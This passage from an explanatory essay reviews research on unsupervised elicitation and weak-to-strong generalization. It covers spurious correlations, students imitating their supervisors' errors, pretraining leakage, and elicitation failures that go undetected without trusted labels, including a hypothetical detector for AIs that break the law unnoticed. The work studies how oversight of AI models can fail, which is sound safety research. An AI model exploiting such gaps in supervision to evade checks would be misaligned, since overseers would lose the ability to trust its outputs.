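Both ideas helped on some tests, but no method did well on all of them. The PCA ensembles were the only methods to avoid the political bias on LIAR, but they didn't avoid the bias toward toxicity on Civil Comments. The researchers also tried the normalization from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, which aims to remove distracting features, but it didn't appreciably improve results with the professor's answers.

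### Would weak labels protect the student?

The stress tests did not include finetuning or weak-to-strong methods. Canavan and colleagues note that weak-to-strong methods use confidence losses similar to the ones they tested, but the results may not apply to those methods because weak labels could change the outcome.

In the math test, suppose a supervisor ignores the professor and labels 70% of the pairs correctly. Its labels match the professor only 50% of the time, so they steer the student toward the truth. Now suppose the supervisor defers to the professor on 60% of pairs and is 70% accurate on the rest. Its labels match the professor 80% of the time and the truth only 58% of the time. Weak labels therefore protect the student from a salient cue only if the cue doesn't also mislead the supervisor. People are often swayed by authority and political leaning, so human labels may offer little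 protection against those cues.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) provides more direct evidence. A spurious correlation is a pattern that usually accompanies the right answer without determining it. For instance, photographs of cows usually show pastures and photographs of camels usually show deserts, so a classifier may learn to recognize the background instead of the animal. Images with an unusual background form a minority group.

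Their theory covers linear models with the same division of data as the standard setup. Let a be the share of minority items in the supervisor's labeled data, b the share in the data it labels for the student, and t the share in the test data. If the two models represent the background in completely different ways, the errors due to the spurious correlation are proportional to

(t − a)² for the supervisor and (b − a)² for the student.

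When a and b are equal, the student's error from this source disappears. But suppose the supervisor learns from data with 40% minority items, then labels data with only 10%, and the test data is balanced. The supervisor's error is then proportional to 0.01 and the student's to 0.09. If the groups are far enough apart, this extra error outweighs what the student gains by averaging out noise, and the student ends up worse than its supervisor however many weak labels it gets.

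This failure occurs even under the theory's favorable assumption that the student's features separate the object from the background at least as well as the supervisor's do. It occurs because the supervisor is most reliable on the mixture of data it learned from, but the student learns from the supervisor's labels on a different mixture.

Liu and colleagues tested this on four datasets with five pretrained vision models, training only a classifier on top of frozen features. When the supervisor had learned from imbalanced data, students outperformed the supervisor most consistently if their own data had the same imbalance. Making the student's data more balanced reduced the gain. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that plain training usually uses the strong model's abilities less fully when the supervisor's training data differ from the data it labels.

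Liu and colleagues retrained each strong student on the weak labels for the items it was most confident about, using a loss that limits the influence of wrong labels. This improved accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with an average relative gain of 4% to 12% depending on the dataset. When the student's data were balanced and the supervisor's were not, part of the benefit came from dropping minority items, which made the student's data more like the supervisor's. Selecting items by confidence therefore helped without necessarily identifying the correct labels.

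### Two reasons for optimistic results

Experiments on existing models may also make salience look more trustworthy than it will be later. Burns and colleagues were concerned that future models may imitate their supervisors more readily than current ones, and that the pretraining text already covered many of the tasks they tested. Both problems probably inflate today's results.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses the term "imitation saliency" for the problem of a strong model imitating its supervisor's mistakes. If a model is good at predicting human mistakes, "what a person would say" may be one of its most salient concepts.

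Using fewer human labels would only partly solve this. A model that labels its own data doesn't pick up the supervisor's mistakes directly, but it learned about human beliefs in pretraining. If a common misconception is more salient to the model than the truth, self-labeling can reproduce the misconception even when no human label contains it.

Burns and colleagues call the overlap with the pretraining text pretraining leakage. A superhuman ability might instead come from reinforcement learning or from patterns that no text spells out, which could make it harder to draw out. They expect leakage to inflate prompting results most. If so, it matters most for unsupervised methods such as ICM, which begin by prompting the model. The image experiment with AlexNet and DINO avoided leakage, but its students learned from weak labels, so it provides little evidence about prompting.

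Wen and colleagues considered a narrower version of this concern, that the Llama models had already seen the test questions. One of their arguments against it is that the models scored close to chance when asked directly, but Shrivastava and colleagues have since traced some of those low scores to a formatting problem, which weakens the argument. A better argument is that the conversations used for the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant were certainly not in its pretraining data. But that doesn't rule out leakage in the broader sense, because people have written a lot about what makes an answer helpful or harmless.

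### Failures that nobody notices

In all these experiments, the researchers found the failures by comparing the labels with true ones. A developer who needs unsupervised elicitation usually has no true labels for the task, and the remaining measures can look good even when the labels are wrong. A probe for Alice's opinion can have a CCS loss of zero, and labels based on political leaning can be coherent and confident. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a system for detecting AIs that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. People might not discover that the system was inadequate until it failed catastrophically.

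EleutherAI reached a similar conclusion because its results varied greatly between datasets. The team argues that even if a model generalizes well, verifying this takes "a ground-truth signal more reliable than naive human supervision". Burns and colleagues list estimating a student's errors without labels as an open problem.

A small trusted set can reveal a large failure. With 50 trusted labels, the standard error of measured accuracy is at most about 7 percentage points, so an 80% accurate method is easy to distinguish from guessing. It is harder to detect a method that follows a good but fallible authority. If the authority is right 90% of the time, only about 5 of 50 randomly chosen items can show whether the method follows the authority or the truth. Similarly, if 1% of items are malicious, a random sample of 500 contains about 5 of them. Trusted labels are more informative on items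 where two plausible concepts disagree, but choosing those items requires some idea of what the competing concept might be.

Farquhar and colleagues add that supervision is also difficult, because people can label what they believe to be true or what they think the model knows, and either may differ from what it actually knows. Farquhar and colleagues would be more optimistic about unsupervised methods if someone showed that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from the beliefs of people it simulates, or found an objective way to tell whether a method had recovered that knowledge.

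Proponents' best reply is that unsupervised elicitation was always meant to involve people. Wen and colleagues propose that people write a constitution, the set of principles an assistant should follow. ICM would then label which of two responses follows each principle better, and people would check that the model interprets the principles as intended. Wen and colleagues suggest using scalable oversight for this check. These techniques help people judge work they couldn't evaluate alone, for instance by having another model critique it.

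This division of labor lets people state what they want once instead of judging thousands of difficult cases, and they can focus their checks on a few revealing cases. It would also have solved the poem task, since the principle that good poems mention the sun is easy to write and check.

The LIAR result is the main evidence against relying on written principles alone. The prompt explicitly asked about factual correctness, but most methods sorted by political leaning anyway. Larger models may follow such instructions better. The LIAR test was run only on the 8-billion-parameter model, so it can't rule this out. The human check would still have to catch the cases where larger models don't follow the instructions, and reviewers who share the model's bias or can't tell which political claims are true would approve the same wrong labels.
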